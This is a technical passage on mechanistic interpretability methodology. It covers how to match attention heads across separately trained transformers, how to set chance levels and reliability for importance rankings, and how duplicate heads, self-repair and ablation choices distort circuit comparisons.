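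Cosine similarity between attention patterns also has a baseline well above zero. Attention weights are never negative, and the first token can attend only to itself, so any two heads have a positive similarity. A head that attends only to the previous token and a head that spreads its attention evenly have a similarity of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. This change in baseline could explain part of the fall in stability that Bali and colleagues observe with longer prompts.

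### One-to-one assignment

One-to-one assignment gives each head exactly one partner and chooses the pairs that maximise total similarity. A layer of four heads has only 24 possible assignments, so a computer can try them all. Larger layers need the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best assignment in time proportional to the cube of the number of heads.

Here is an invented table of similarities between the heads of one layer in models A and B.

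| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Best-match pairing from model A matches both A1 and A2 to B2 and leaves B3 unused, with an average similarity of 0.70. Pairing from model B instead matches both B2 and B3 to A1 and leaves A2 unused, with an average of 0.69. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) notes the same asymmetry in a best-match score for individual units.

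A simple fix would be to take the highest similarity in the table, remove both heads, and repeat. That pairs A1 with B2 (0.90), then A3 with B1 and A4 with B4, and leaves A2 with B3 at 0.20. The average drops to 0.54. The best assignment gives up a little on A1 to save A2:

- A1 with B3 (0.80)
- A2 with B2 (0.85)
- A3 with B1 (0.75)
- A4 with B4 (0.30)

The total is 2.70, for an average of 0.675. No assignment can do better. The four row maxima add up to 2.80, but they use B2 twice. Moving A1 to B3 fixes that and lowers the total by 0.10, the smallest possible reduction.

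One-to-one assignment can mislead, as with A4 and B4, because it gives every head a partner even if the other model contains nothing like it. If unrelated heads typically have similarities of 0.2 or 0.3, these two were paired only because they were left over. A researcher can set a minimum similarity and leave heads below it unpaired, but should then report how many were excluded, since agreement among well-matched heads tends to look better than agreement across all heads.

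One-to-one assignment doesn't remove the upward bias in similarity either. Suppose the *dissimilarities* between four heads in one model and four in another are pure noise, drawn independently from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Pairing each head with its best match lowers the average dissimilarity to 0.25, and the best one-to-one assignment lowers it to 0.36. (The expected minimum total for four pairs is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 ≈ 1.42.) With either method, unrelated heads would look related to anyone who took 1 as the chance level.

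*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best match, the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, and a stricter count of features that get the same one-to-one partner from two separate sets of weights, with a similarity above 0.7 in both. A study of heads could similarly match them once on attention patterns and once on outputs, then count the heads that get the same partner both times.

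### What to match on

Attention patterns are convenient for comparing heads across models because both models' patterns refer to the same tokens. However, two heads can attend to the same positions and copy different information from them.

Weights reflect both where a head attends and what it copies. Tran and colleagues compare heads by the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices. They add the squared distances between the two models' products and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the assignment with the lowest total. They tested this on models with four heads per layer by trying all 24 orders in the first layer and merging the two models' weights under each one. They ranked the orders by how little merging raised the loss, and the order their method chose had an average rank between 2.2 and 4.7, depending on the dataset and position encoding.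 That is far better than chance, but the closest weights didn't always give the best order. The test also favoured the method, because the models shared all their weights outside that layer.

Fully independent models may also use different coordinates for their residual streams, so two heads could do the same job and still have very different weight products. Li and Shen first find the rotation and scaling that best align the weights that read from and write to the residual stream. They compare heads only after this alignment, so if it is poor, the head matching will be too.

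A third option is to match heads by what they output on the same text. For every pair of heads, *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) finds the reordering of one head's coordinates that correlates best with the other's, then pairs the heads based on how well they correlate. *A correlation-permutation approach for speech-music encoders model merging* (2025) also pairs whole heads before it aligns the coordinates inside them. Both use a head's output before the final matrix multiplication, where reordering coordinates undoes only some of the possible changes of basis. To avoid this problem, one could compare what the heads add to the residual stream. Centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure that Bali and colleagues apply to the residual stream, would suit this comparison because rotating the coordinates doesn't affect it.

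Whichever measure a researcher uses to match heads, it should be computed on different prompts from the importance scores. If the same fox-and-owl prompts supply both, an odd prompt can give two heads similar attention patterns and similar patching scores, which makes agreement between matched heads look higher than it is. A researcher could match heads on ordinary text and patch on the fox-and-owl prompts.

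Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a design of this kind to compare features of image models. Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different seeds, paired their features one-to-one by direction, and removed each feature and its partner separately. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the model's output on held-out images differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature. Across three settings, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners. Li also made copies of the autoencoders that kept every feature's direction but scrambled which inputs activated it. The copied features matched the originals perfectly by direction, but no pair passed. Attention heads may behave differently from autoencoder features, but the experiment shows that a high matching score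 doesn't guarantee a similar causal effect.

Matched heads can also agree in importance because their attention varies by similar amounts. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between the variance of a head's attention and how much the model's loss changed after replacing that head. Attention variance can therefore predict importance within a single model. Matching on attention patterns will tend to pair high-variance heads with each other, so their importance may agree somewhat even if they belong to different circuits.

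### Grouping heads by a functional test

A researcher can also avoid pairing heads by labelling them with a test of what they do. One such test, the induction score, has the model read a sequence of random tokens twice. The score is a head's average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its earlier occurrence in the first. After labelling the induction heads in each model, the researcher can compare their importance as a group, even if one model has two and the other has three.

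*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* uses this approach to look for heads that attend to the previous token in several training runs at each of four Pythia model sizes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses it to look for heads that may help resolve ambiguous words, in nine runs of Pythia-14m at 154 points during training. Both test whether heads of a given type appear at similar depths and times, which doesn't require ranking the heads.

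The labels depend on a cutoff. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found many previous-token and induction heads in GPT-2 small and labeled only the top ten of each. With a cutoff like this, ten heads always get each label, even in a model where only two show the behavior. Labels can also differ between studies of the same model. When Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated an earlier test for heads that attend to previous copies of the current token, they replaced one of the three heads on the original list with another that scored higher.

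Functional tests also cover only the functions researchers have thought to test, so many heads may have no label. The tests can also reintroduce the circularity. An induction score and a patching score on fox-and-owl prompts both measure how well a head continues repeated patterns, so it would be unsurprising if the labelled heads ranked near the top in every model. It is more informative to compare how much of the total effect those heads account for in each model.

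### Setting a chance level

After matching, the researcher computes Spearman's correlation between the paired heads' importance scores. Suppose that separate patching prompts gave these scores for the heads in the assignment example:

| Pair | Score in A | Score in B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| A2, B2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| A3, B1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 3 | 4 |
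| A4, B4 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 4 | 3 |

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. We can find the chance level by keeping the pairs as they are and shuffling model B's importance scores among its heads. Of the 24 possible shuffles, 4 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a result this good would occur by luck one time in six. Even a perfect 1.0 would occur one time in 24, so one layer of four heads can't provide much evidence.

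In models with several layers, the shuffle should again stay within each layer, so that a shared depth pattern raises the shuffled correlations as much as the real one. Any correlation above the shuffled average then reflects agreement about which heads matter *within* layers. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* removes layer effects differently, by subtracting each layer's average rank before correlating. This changed its correlation only from 0.72 to 0.73, so depth did not explain the agreement.

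To get a chance level for the similarity of matched heads, one has to shuffle which input in one model corresponds to which input in the other. Renumbering the heads would not work, because the matching would undo it. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs this way, repeat the entire search after each shuffle, and record the maximum each time. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same procedure. For attention heads, this would mean comparing patterns on mismatched prompts and rerunning the assignment after every shuffle. Two previous-token heads would still look alike on mismatched prompts of equal length, since they attend to the previous token whatever it is. Comparing against this chance level therefore detects only similarity that depends on the text, and would miss some real shared behaviour.

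*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, correcting a maximum similarity score for chance can reverse the ranking of two pairs of models, because the pair with the higher raw similarity may also have the higher chance level. Reporting both raw and corrected figures is therefore safer.

One shuffle isn't enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared a set of induction-related heads with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. In Pythia 1B, ablating the first random set gave 36% on the outcome measure, but eight further sets averaged only 8%. The paper recommends using at least five random sets when the control's effect is large or unexpected. For a rank correlation, thousands of shuffles take almost no compute.

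Head numbers can also affect a comparison when scores tie. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compared the top ten heads in two versions of a model with 1,024 heads, one of them trained with 75% of its weights set to zero. Many heads had equal scores, and the software broke ties by head number, so it tended to pick the same head numbers in both models. The average overlap was 0.666, but it fell to 0.028 when ties were broken at random. Raw patching scores rarely tie, but rounding them or setting small effects to zero can create many ties.

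### How many models are enough?

For two unrelated rankings of $n$ heads, Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. With 8 heads this is about 0.38, so a correlation of 0.4 from one pair of models is weak evidence that their rankings are related. With 24 heads it is 0.21, and with 144 heads it is 0.08.

Training more models helps, but less than the number of pairs suggests. Five models form ten pairs, and each model appears in four of them. This overlap matters once some of the models really agree. If all the rankings are pure noise, it does no harm, because the ten correlations are still uncorrelated with each other and their average has a standard deviation of 0.38/√10, or 0.12.

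If four of five models correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0 with the fifth, six pairs have a correlation of 0.8 and four have a correlation of 0, for an average of 0.48. Treating the ten pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.13, but the whole spread comes from the fifth model. Removing that model would raise the average to 0.80, while removing any one of the others would lower it to 0.40.

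Resampling models instead of pairs corrects this. Each resample consists of five models drawn at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, and the correlations are averaged over all pairs of different models in it. The standard deviation of these averages over many resamples estimates the uncertainty. In this example it is about 0.25, almost twice the naive figure, and the middle 95% of the averages runs from 0 to 0.8. Five models are too few to show whether models like the odd one out are rare or common.

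*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) resamples whole models in this way when it averages results over several language models, and cautions that related models aren't independent samples of model families. Likewise, five checkpoints from one training run, or five models fine-tuned from the same weights, share a single random start, so they can't replace five models trained from separate random starts.

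## What happens to the ranking when several heads in a layer do the same job?

Matching heads one-to-one works best when both models divide the work among their heads in the same way, and training doesn't guarantee that. One run may produce a single strong induction head, and another may produce two weaker ones or two that can each do the whole job alone. These models can behave identically and still have very different importance rankings.

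Duplicate heads like these do the same job because of how training went. This duplication is separate from permutation symmetry, which holds for all the heads in a layer, whatever their jobs.

### Heads that share the work

Suppose model A has one layer of four heads, which add 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.0 to the logit difference (these numbers are invented). The head that adds 1.0 continues repeated patterns. In model B, two heads continue repeated patterns and add 0.5 each, while the other two do the same jobs as A's 0.6 and 0.1 heads and add the same amounts. Both layers add 1.7 in total, but the 0.6 head ranks second in A and first in B.

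Matching the heads by what they do doesn't solve this. A's pattern head resembles both pattern heads in B but can be matched with only one, so the other has to be matched with A's idle head. Spearman's correlation between the matched scores is then only 0.32, with tied scores given their average rank.

Two trained heads would almost never score exactly 0.5 each. If the partner of A's pattern head scores 0.51 and the other head scores 0.49, the correlation is 0.6. If the scores are swapped, it is 0. So changing each score by only 0.02 can make the models seem to agree fairly well or not at all. Measurement error alone could cause such a change. If each score has an independent standard error of 0.02, the measured order of these two heads will be wrong about one time in four.

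### When either head is enough

Duplicates can also hide each other completely. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) includes a toy transformer with one layer and two heads, each of which adds 1 to the residual stream. The next step turns the total $x$ into

$$1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

With both heads working, $x$ is 2 and the output is 1. Removing one head lowers $x$ to 1 but leaves the output at 1. The output drops to 0 only when both heads are removed.

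Heads that do the same job form the OR gate from the earlier discussion of noising and denoising. The table compares how this OR gate, a single head, and two heads whose effects add up each affect a ranking. In every column, the job is worth 1.0 and an unrelated head adds 0.6.

| | One head does the job | Two heads add 0.5 each | Either of two heads is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one of these heads | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
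| Denoising one of these heads | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Patching both together, in either direction | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rank of the unrelated head by noising | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rank of the unrelated head by denoising | 2 | 1 | 3 |

When either of two heads can do the layer's most important job alone, noising ranks both as low as heads that do nothing, while denoising ranks both at the top.

Both arrangements seem to occur in GPT-2 small. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the John-and-Mary task from earlier, known as indirect object identification (IOI). They counted a connection between components as an OR input if only denoising detected it, and as additive if both patching directions did. OR inputs to a given component came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads. In contrast, the contributions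 of the three name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, add up at the output. Additive connections contributed considerably more to the output than OR connections, so split importance may be a bigger concern in this circuit than hidden importance.

However, a hidden effect doesn't prove that two parts are duplicates. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested removing three connections from GPT-2 on the same task. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%. The three connections lie one after another on a single path, from the input through an MLP and one attention head to the output, so they can't be copies of each other. It isn't obvious why cutting this path in two places does so much more damage than cutting it in one.

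### Self-repair

A head can also look unimportant because later components make up for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this self-repair by comparing the head's direct effect with how much the correct token's logit falls when the head is removed. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit without passing through any later component. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

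Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on unrelated text and averaged the results over a million tokens. For many heads, this changed the logit less than the head's direct effect would suggest, and the same was true in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. The rest of the model usually repaired only part of the loss, and the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda reject any simple rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired".

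On a narrow task, other heads can compensate almost completely for the ones removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 small, and the margin between the right and wrong names changed by only 0.28 from an original 2.57. Eight known backup heads compensated for most of the loss. Removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

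Denoising finds duplicates that are both active, but it should miss a backup that stays idle until another head fails. The backup does almost nothing in the clean run, so patching in its saved output restores little. Gong and colleagues prove a related result for measurements on the intact model. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone as a head that never matters.

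*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole layers. When one layer of heads was removed, a later layer seemed to take over its function. As a result, importance measured by direct effect correlated much less with importance measured by ablation than one would expect. A ranking by direct effect therefore can't replace a patching ranking.

Some of the repair comes from the final normalization rather than from other heads. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so this division scales up everything that remains, including the evidence for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. They examined one Pythia-160M head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Rescaling boosted the remaining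 logits on 91% of those tokens when they substituted output from unrelated text, on 99% with mean ablation, and on all of them with zero ablation. The choice of ablation method therefore affects how much repair a ranking includes.

Researchers also disagree about whether backups really switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent backups are counterweights, which push against a component all the time and merely stop pushing once it is gone. They tested this by weakening a component's signal in steps. Writing $\lambda$ for its strength, with 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for the signal from the opposite prompt, they fitted another component's contribution with a straight line:

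$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A counterweight has a negative $\gamma$. For example, a hypothetical head with $E(\lambda) = 0.2 - 0.5\lambda$ contributes −0.3 in the normal model and 0.2 once the signal is neutral. A researcher who saw only the gain of 0.5 might well call this head a backup, but the contribution of a backup that switches on would stay flat until the signal had weakened enough, and then rise.

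Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 in four models. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that these fits don't rule out other smooth curves. Most of the tests used true-or-false questions and examined single neurons and similarly small units. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights. They also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, though the models, tasks and components were different.

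A counterweight has a negative score in the intact model, so a ranking that ignores the sign can place it near the top. But such a ranking can't distinguish a dormant backup from the irrelevant heads, because the backup scores zero.

Self-repair could also reorder heads between training runs. Suppose the same head has a direct effect of 0.5 in two models, but the first model repairs 0.3 of it and the second only 0.1. The head's ablation scores are then 0.2 and 0.4, so it ranks below a head that scores 0.3 in both models in the first and above that head in the second. The studies of self-repair described here used released models rather than sets of retrained copies, so they don't show how much repair varies between runs.

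### A circuit search that depends on head order

Duplicates cause a different problem for automated circuit searches. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, a widely used search algorithm. ACDC starts with all the connections between a model's components and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it replaces the clean signal with a corrupted one or with zero. If this changes the output by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection before testing the next.

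Chen, Yang and colleagues explain that when either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, ACDC keeps whichever head it tests last. If it starts with head 1, removing that head changes nothing because head 2 still works, so ACDC deletes head 1. Removing head 2 then eliminates the behaviour, so ACDC keeps head 2. The original ACDC paper had already acknowledged that neither ACDC nor the two other methods it tested found both heads in the toy model above.

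By default, ACDC visits the heads in each layer in numerical order. Chen, Jin and colleagues varied only this order, keeping the model (GPT-2), the task (IOI) and the threshold fixed.

| Replacement signal | Connections in an average circuit | In every circuit | In at least one circuit | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a corrupted prompt | 353 | 174 | 608 | 28.6% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 4.3% |

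The overlap is the number of connections that appear in every circuit divided by the number that appear in at least one. Adding runs can't raise it, and any two circuits must overlap at least this much, so 28.6% understates how similar a typical pair is. The 174 shared connections make up about half of an average circuit, but with zero ablation the shared part is only about 14%. The circuits still got 91% and 88% of the answers right on average.

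Renumbering a model's heads can therefore change the circuit that ACDC returns, even though it leaves the model's function unchanged. Two retrained models could contain the same circuit and produce different search results, even if the researcher matched their heads perfectly afterward. Before attributing a difference to training, a researcher should run ACDC with several head orders on each model. Single-head patching doesn't have this problem, because each test leaves all the other heads intact.

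Duplicate heads probably don't account for all of the variation. Chen, Yang and colleagues modified ACDC to use noising and denoising together, which should keep both heads of an OR pair. Across 30 random seeds for the search, this reduced the average difference between two IOI circuits by only 3.4 connections for circuits of 100 connections and 127 for circuits of 5,000, or about 3% of the circuit's size in both cases. ACDC never restores a deleted connection, so any effect that depends on earlier deletions can make the result depend on the search order.

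### Reporting scores, pairs and averages

The simplest remedy is to report scores alongside ranks. In the four-head example, swapping 0.51 and 0.49 lowered Spearman's correlation from 0.6 to 0, but it lowers the Pearson correlation between the scores only from 0.51 to 0.44. Reporting scores helps with near-ties, but it doesn't combine the scores of two heads that share a job in one model, and a hidden head still scores zero.

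Patching in both directions takes twice as much compute, but it can help detect redundant heads. If two heads each score near 0 by noising and near 1 by denoising, each may well be compensating when the other is noised. To check, one can patch them together and compute the pairwise interaction, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For noising, this is 0 when the two heads contribute additively and 1.0 when either is enough.

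Noising heads in pairs isn't always enough. If any one of three heads can do the job, noising any two of them still has no effect, so all the single scores and pairwise interactions are zero. An effect appears only when all three are noised. The number of combinations also grows quickly with group size, from 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small to 487,344 triples.

A head's Shapley value, a measure from game theory, is the average amount it adds when heads are restored to a corrupted run one at a time, taken over every possible order. If either of two heads is enough on its own, the first one restored adds 1.0 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) lists the conditions that define Shapley values, including that interchangeable contributors receive equal values and that all the values add up to the total effect.

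Shapley values solve the problem of hidden heads, and they don't depend on whether the researcher noises or denoises. They divide credit fairly within one model, but they don't solve the problem of split importance, because the ranking of individual heads still depends on how many heads share each job. A single head that does the job gets 1.0, while two duplicates get 0.5 each, so the unrelated 0.6 head still moves from second place to first. With four duplicates, each would get only 0.25.

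Exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of clean and corrupted heads. An eight-head model needs only 256 runs per pair of prompts, but GPT-2 small has far too many combinations to run without sampling. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) keeps the number small by applying the method inside a single head, to its query, key and value inputs. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores whole heads but keeps only the single and pairwise terms, which it calculates from how varied the heads' attention is, not from patching. Keeping only those terms with patching effects would give the wrong scores for three duplicate heads. Restoring any one of them has an effect of 1.0, and each pair has an interaction of −1.0, so every head would get 1 − ½(1 + 1) = 0 instead of the correct 1/3.

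### Patching groups of heads

Patching all the heads that do the same job as a group avoids both problems, and the ranking is then of jobs rather than heads. In the table of one-head and two-head arrangements, the job then scores 1.0 in every column. In the four-head example, combining B's two pattern heads gives the jobs scores of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 in both models, so the rankings agree perfectly.

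Groups of heads that do the same job are hard to find. Gong and colleagues start from a known set of important heads, remove it, and rank every other head by how much its ablation effect grows. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. On the IOI circuit this chance was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. It fell to 0.40 when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the growth depends on which heads are missing. The ranking still has false positives near the top, since only 8 of the 141 candidates are known backups. The method also needs a starting set, and if two duplicate heads hide each other's effects completely, a researcher who relies on noising may never think to remove either one.

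Patching groups of heads is easier in small transformers. A model with eight heads has only 255 possible groups, so a researcher can patch every one. But picking whichever groups make two models agree would be as circular as sorting heads by importance, so it is safer to choose the groups in advance with a functional test such as the induction score. Larger groups also tend to have larger effects because they contain more heads, so each group still needs a comparison with random sets of heads of the same size.

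## How repeatable is the ranking within a single model?

A head's importance score is an average over a sample of prompts, so it changes with the sample. If ranking the heads of one model twice, on two sets of prompts, gives a correlation of only 0.60, then a correlation of 0.56 between that model and a matched one is almost as high as could be measured.

### Splitting the prompts in half

The usual check is to randomly split the prompts into two halves, rank the heads on each half, and correlate the two rankings. This correlation is the split-half reliability. Both rankings come from the same model, so the heads don't need matching.

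Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, measured split-half reliability in three models, with 64 short documents per half. They removed the part of a head's output parallel to the head's own value vector at that position and recorded how much the model's loss changed. The loss changes from the two halves correlated at 0.80 in GPT-2 small, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M. The size of the parallel part, which can be measured without intervention, had a reliability above 0.99 in all three. So 64 documents were enough to measure the size of that part reliably, but not the effect of removing it. Removing a whole head usually has a larger effect and may well be more repeatable, so these figures are a reason to check the repeatability of ordinary patching, not an estimate of it.

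Each half contains only half the prompts, so the split-half figure understates the reliability of the full set. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), which compares language models with human word ratings, uses the standard Spearman–Brown adjustment:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}$$

This raises the three figures to about 0.89, 0.59 and 0.69. For $m$ times as many prompts as one half, the general formula is $mr/(1+(m-1)r)$. By that formula, Pythia-160M would need about 800 documents to reach 0.9. (The formula is only approximate for rank correlations.)

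The measured reliability also depends on how the prompts are split. If 500 prompts come from five sentence templates, a random split puts every template in both halves, so high reliability shows only that the ranking holds when the names change. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of heads that copy repeated names, avoids a similar problem by resampling whole templates before resampling the prompts within them. It also chooses and ranks its heads on separate prompts before measuring their effects on held-out ones. Otherwise the top head's score tends to be too high, because that head probably ranked first partly by luck.

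### Correcting for noise

Suppose each measured score is a true score plus a random error. The reliability is then the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from the true scores. If the errors in two models are independent, they increase the variance within each model but leave the covariance between the models unchanged on average. The observed correlation is therefore too low, and one can correct it:

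$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_A R_B}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two reliabilities. With an observed correlation of 0.56 and reliabilities of 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.56/0.8 = 0.70.

The denominator is also the highest correlation to expect between the two models. If both reliabilities are 0.8, two models with identical true scores will correlate at about 0.8. If the reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, the ceiling is 0.6, which is higher than the noisier model's reliability of 0.4. The rule of thumb that two models can't agree better than one model agrees with itself therefore applies to models that are about equally noisy.

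The correction can fail when reliability is low: an observed correlation of 0.15 with reliabilities of 0.1 becomes 1.5, which is impossible. *Measured or Real?* (2026) recommends checking that both reliabilities are clearly above zero, then using their upper confidence bounds in the correction, and reporting no corrected value if the data can't support one. In the first example, upper bounds of 0.88 would give a corrected correlation of 0.64 instead of 0.70.

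The correction also fails if the reliabilities and the correlation come from different numbers of prompts. If 0.8 is the reliability for half the prompts but 0.56 is the correlation over all of them, the correlation should be divided by 0.89, which gives 0.63. Basavaraj and Kumar have this mismatch when they relate head properties to head effects, so they call their adjusted figure a diagnostic rather than an estimate.

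Ranking both models on the same prompts can also make the corrected correlation too high. An unusual prompt can raise the same kind of head in both rankings, so their errors are no longer independent. The observed correlation then includes some shared error, and dividing by the reliabilities inflates it further. The fix is to rank model A on the first half of the prompts and model B on the second, then swap the halves and average the two correlations.

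No version of the formula corrects for badly matched heads. If the models are compared within layers, the reliabilities should also be computed within layers, because when importance varies strongly with depth, the overall ranking can look repeatable even if the order inside each layer is noise.

### How far circuits move when the prompts change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026, revised from a 2025 preprint) studied this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Their three tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement, and "greater-than", where the model has to fill in an end year later than the given start year. They scored connections between components rather than whole heads.

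For IOI in GPT-2 small, the exact effect of every connection was measured on every prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With a gradient-based approximation, it often exceeded the mean.

They conclude that a component's importance is a "volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". That is fair for a single prompt, but a ranking uses scores averaged over many prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean, which is enough to separate a score of 0.8 from 0.6 but not 0.51 from 0.49. Doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same precision, so a noisier approximation needs far more prompts.

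To see how this affects circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and reran a gradient-based circuit search on each. They also tried fresh prompts from the same generator and, for two of the tasks, paraphrases. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Resampled prompts | Fresh prompts | Paraphrases |
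|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject–verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject–verb, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

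The perfect score for GPT-2 small is less impressive than it looks, because that circuit had only one connection. Most of the other circuits were small too, and replacing one connection in a circuit of seven lowers the overlap to 0.75. Because the cutoff is hard, a small change in a connection's score can add it to the circuit or remove it.

Resampled prompts gave less stable circuits than fresh ones, which is odd because two resampled datasets should differ about as much as two fresh datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompt distribution than individual connections are to sampling noise. But Llama-3.2-1B's IOI circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts in the resampling experiment and only 15% in the fresh-prompt one. The two experiments probably differed in something besides the choice of prompts,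 so the 0.39 may overstate how unstable a good circuit would be.

Whole components look more stable than connections. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) took the top 10% of heads and MLPs on each of 1,000 prompts per task, in five models, and collected the components that appeared for at least half the prompts. This shared set covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit with one attribution method and 78.4% with another. These results are weaker evidence about heads, because MLPs made up much of the circuits, and over 93% of them in the two Gemma models with the first method. The two methods also gave different results. Their scores on the same prompt had an average Spearman correlation of 0.36, and their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 between the first method's circuits for two different tasks.

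### Different ablations, different heads

A ranking can repeat almost perfectly across two halves of the prompts and still depend on how the researcher removes a head, because both halves use the same removal method.

Zero and mean ablation can rank the same heads differently. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, zeroing head 3 cut the activity of an induction-like feature (found by a sparse autoencoder) by 57%, which makes head 3 look like the feature's main source. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead raised the feature's activity by 7%. Head 2 had almost no effect when zeroed but raised the activity by 14% under mean ablation, more than head 3 did. The choice of method made little difference for a second feature in the same layer, where ablating head 6 reduced activity by about 30% with either method. These results measure effects on feature activity, not on the model's answer.

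Méloux and colleagues found the same unevenness when they compared replacement with a mean and replacement with activations from a corrupted prompt. For IOI in GPT-2 small, both methods gave the same 20-connection circuit. For greater-than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the two circuits had an overlap of 0.57. Using the median over prompts instead of the sum for the corrupted-prompt circuit lowered its overlap with the mean-ablation circuit to 0.09. All three greater-than circuits disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so their performance gives no reason to prefer one.

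Faithfulness scores vary for similar reasons. They measure how much of a model's behaviour remains when a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit. For the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, ablating the heads outside the circuit leaves 87% of the full model's logit difference, while ablating the connections outside it leaves nearly 150%. The score also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. On a question with three possible answers, removing all the relevant information with mean ablation reduces accuracy to chance, about 33%. Using activations from another prompt can push the model towards that prompt's answer, which reduces accuracy to zero.

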